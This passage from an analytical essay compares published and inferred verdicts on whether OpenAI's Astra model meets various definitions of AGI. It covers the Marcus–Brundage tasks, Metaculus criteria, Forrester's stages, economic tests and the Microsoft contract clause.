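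8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regarded success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 require work of prize-winning quality. Only seven tasks remain without them, so a system must complete at least one of the three to reach eight.

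Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues concrete, but the list fits that standard poorly. Nearly all well-educated adults can follow a film, but hardly any could write a screenplay with a chance at an Oscar, and most would also fail tasks 6 and 10. Forrester complains that several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is a fair criticism if the list is meant to set a minimum for general intelligence. The criticism matters less for what Marcus and Brundage claimed, because passing a very hard test can be strong evidence of generality, even though failing it would show much less.

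Nobody seems to have judged Astra on all ten tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 results and its run through Montezuma's Revenge are relevant to the fourth task. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth, although one proof doesn't show that it could handle arbitrary proofs. A judge might well accept a solution to Navier–Stokes as equal to a Nobel-calibre discovery, but the credit would go to the internal model that found it.

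Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this kind of standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin tested GPT-5.6 by having it move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but only with three hours of supervision. GPT-5.6 is an older model, so this is weak evidence about Astra.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the main definitions to Astra. The second column records whether anyone has published a verdict. Everything in the third column is inferred from indirect evidence, such as earlier models' scores.

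| Definition | Published verdict | Inferred verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | Never tested in full | Probably met in ability, doubtful on the exact wording | Whether Astra visited all 24 rooms, and how many SAT exams it trained on |
| Strong question | Never tested | Not met | Assembling the model car |
| Strong question without robotics | Never tested | Undecided | The two-hour adversarial Turing test |
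| Strong question without robotics, plus five 40-hour projects | Never tested | Probably not met | Finishing at least four of the projects |
| Ten abilities at 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Never tested | Not met | Storing long-term memories |
| "Competent" level (Morris and colleagues) | Never tested | Undecided | The unspecified share of tasks a system must pass |
| Ten percentiles (Burnell and colleagues) | Never tested | None possible | The scheme has no pass mark |
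| OpenAI's charter | Never tested | Not met if manual work counts, otherwise undecided | Which work counts, and how well Astra does it unsupervised |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Never tested as a set | Probably not met | At least one prize-calibre task |
| First of four stages (Forrester) | Met, according to Forrester | Met | Supervised work within one domain |

The only published verdict that Astra meets a definition of AGI comes from Forrester, a research and advisory firm, whose definition is the least demanding. Unlike most commentators, Forrester had written down its criteria in advance, in August 2025. Its definition requires software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, and many people would say such a system is neither general nor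 autonomous. Even so, Forrester judged that Astra barely passed the threshold for learning, and it called collaboration the "thin leg".

Whether Astra meets the criteria of the weak question depends heavily on how strictly one reads them. Brockman's remarks were not about these criteria, so they do not settle the question as a developers' statement. If a committee decided that Astra qualified, the answer would probably be early September 2026.

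The model car is the clearest obstacle to Astra meeting the strong question's criteria, because nobody has shown Astra building anything of the kind. Without the robotics requirement, Astra would probably meet the written criteria with little trouble, and the verdict would depend on a long Turing test that nobody has run.

**Added agency criterion.** Astra's reported time horizon is a 40-hour working week at a 50% success rate, which implies about a 19% chance of finishing at least four of five projects of that length. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网 on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, gives much lower figures for Astra: 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures may describe Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that also has a 12-hour horizon, but the ratio between them is still informative. If Astra's horizon shrank by the same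 factor of about ten, it would fall from 40 hours at 50% to just under four at 80%. Astra would then meet a requirement for 40-hour tasks at a 50% success rate but fail one for five-hour tasks at 80%.

**Graded definitions.** Astra would surely beat GPT-5's total of 57% on the ten abilities, given how far other scores have risen. But to reach 100%, it would have to store new memories over days and weeks. According to Forrester, Astra lost what it had learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ended.

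OpenAI's own definition is also untested. The company has a benchmark of tasks from paid occupations, called GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. A high score would not have settled whether Astra meets the definition, because doing well on separate tasks is not the same as doing a whole job. Still, Brockman made his claim without a GDPval result, the most relevant evidence OpenAI could easily have supplied.

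### People want the word for different things

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everything about Astra were known. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) distinguishes six meanings of "AGI": a human-level generalist, an efficient learner, an economic worker, an autonomous agent, an inventor, and the beginning of an era. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI". To qualify under the last meaning, Astra only has to mark the point at which AI starts to reorganise institutions, which is roughly what Brockman claimed. Claims of AGI in this sense are the hardest to disprove, because one can always say that the reorganisation has begun.

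Bauschard, who writes about education, argues that a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it satisfied everyone's definition. That seems right. A teacher setting homework needs to know whether Astra can do it, and Astra's inability to assemble a car is irrelevant. An employer deciding whether to leave Astra unsupervised for a week needs to know how reliable it is.

An economist may want "AGI" to mean something else. Halperin would look for AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. As a rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI to raise growth by several points. Halperin says that Astra did not raise real rates much. Roytburg also describes a study by two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term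 Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

This is a reasonable test of whether investors expect an economic transformation, but a poor way to tell whether a machine is general. Investors could be wrong about what Astra can do, or they could be right and still expect regulation and slow adoption to limit its effect.

### A vague destination matters more near the end

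Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the problem to a road trip, where a vague destination matters more as the car gets closer. Someone driving from Boston to "the Los Angeles area" can head west for days without choosing a suburb. On the last afternoon, two passengers who had different suburbs in mind will disagree about whether they have arrived, even though they agreed on every turn until then.

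Legg has put the gap between minimal and full AGI at three to six years. When he suggested the term in 2001, a gap of that size would have made little difference to a forecast of several decades. The definitions have not moved further apart since then, but Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, so the gap is at least as long as the expected wait.

虎嗅网 goes further and argues that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end it. It notes that OpenAI's executives gave three different answers, that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, that it was 80% of the way there, and that it was a "spiritual" concept. This reasoning holds only if AGI means a system that satisfies every definition at once. If AGI means matching a typical person at most cognitive tasks, such a system could exist while people whose definitions require a robot or Einstein-level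 ability continue to deny it.

### Astra's abilities are uneven

A person's abilities vary too, but within limits that other people are used to. Someone who could solve nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath would be one of the best mathematicians alive, and colleagues would assume that this person could also operate a computer. Astra solved 97.6% of those problems and completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld. On AutomationBench, another of the benchmarks in AGI Society's comparison, it scored 41.4%. (These percentages are not on a common scale, since a low score may only mean that a benchmark is hard, and the comparison gives no human score for most of them.)

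An uneven system provides good examples for both enthusiasts, who can cite theorems, and sceptics, who can cite a San Francisco shop that an AI runs by itself. 虎嗅网 reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and that the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests indiscriminately. Astra was a week old when that report appeared, so an earlier model must have made most of those decisions.

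Whether uneven performance counts against generality depends partly on how generality is defined. Hassabis wants consistent performance over the full human range, so one serious gap disqualifies a system. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models. As Musser explains this view, predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that can do it can also attempt an open-ended range of other tasks, and doing some of them badly doesn't make it narrow.

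Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that current systems are not AGI. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. Goertzel says Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. By his account, Astra can match an expert at the work the expert gives it, which is more than some definitions of AGI require. Goertzel and Agüera y Arcas could therefore agree about nearly everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

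### Who is moving the goalposts?

Musser describes how AI researchers used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance, such as those in chess, Go and then chatbots. Forrester accuses independent critics of still doing this by moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It points out that Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with the list from the bet.

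The charge against Marcus is not very convincing. The bet is older than that definition, and both are older than Astra, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing the results. The switch also wouldn't have changed the answer, since Astra probably fails both. The complaint would be stronger against a critic who quotes whichever standard the latest model hasn't met, because some such standard will always exist.

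Marcus makes the opposite accusation in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that people who announce AGI do so by redefining it, and that they confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. Huang's case fits this description well. In March he took AGI to mean the ability to build a billion-dollar company, and in September he didn't mention that standard.

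Changing a criterion after a machine meets it can also be justified. Once models that could not hold a conversation had scored above 90% on Winograd schemas, it would have been unreasonable to keep treating the test as proof of understanding. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI after the ARC-AGI-3 result, and its next benchmark will focus on invention. Such a change is justified if the people making it can say what the old test failed to measure, and would have accepted that reason before knowing which system passed. Astra's critics can usually say what the old test missed, but it is hard to check whether they would have accepted that reason beforehand unless they wrote it down then.

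### Money and the Microsoft clause

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that trained Astra, and Roytburg reports that Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI. It did, although Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next day of trading, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends more heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

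The term AGI once had a direct legal meaning in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so a declaration that AGI had arrived could have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable models. Hanna and Bender cite the leaked agreement that contained the $100 billion profit test. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, much as a Metaculus committee can settle the site's question on weak AI.

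According to 虎嗅网, a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger, which is consistent with Brockman's remark at the briefing. The two companies had previously tried a profit target and then a panel. A date is the easiest of the three to judge, but it doesn't depend on what AI can do.

The change also affects how much weight to give Brockman's words. Under the old terms, an OpenAI president who announced AGI might have started a dispute with the company's largest partner. Announcing it now carries little risk. Siegler concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. According to Information Age, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman may well be sincere, but it would be hard to tell a sincere statement from a promotional one.

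### Does the term have any scientific content?

Hanna and Bender go further than the other critics, calling AGI a vague term that does not refer to any particular imminent technology. They argue that promises of AGI help justify public spending on data centres and limits on regulation, and they advise asking what social or political problems the person invoking AGI wants to hide. Johnson reaches a similar view from the study of measurement, describing AGI as "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

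This criticism is hard to answer when it is aimed at Huang's post. Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI, so nothing Astra did or failed to do could show the claim to be wrong. The criticism is much weaker against the Metaculus questions. They may have faults, but anyone with a full recording can count the rooms Astra entered.

Hanna and Bender could reply that the label adds nothing to the tests, and a forecaster could indeed delete "weakly general" from the weak question without changing how it resolves. But most people who read the forecast care about the label, because they assume that a system able to pass these four tests could do a great deal else. That assumption can be tested. If Astra met every criterion of the strong question and then failed at the trivial tasks that Walsh expects an eight-year-old to manage, that would be strong evidence against it.
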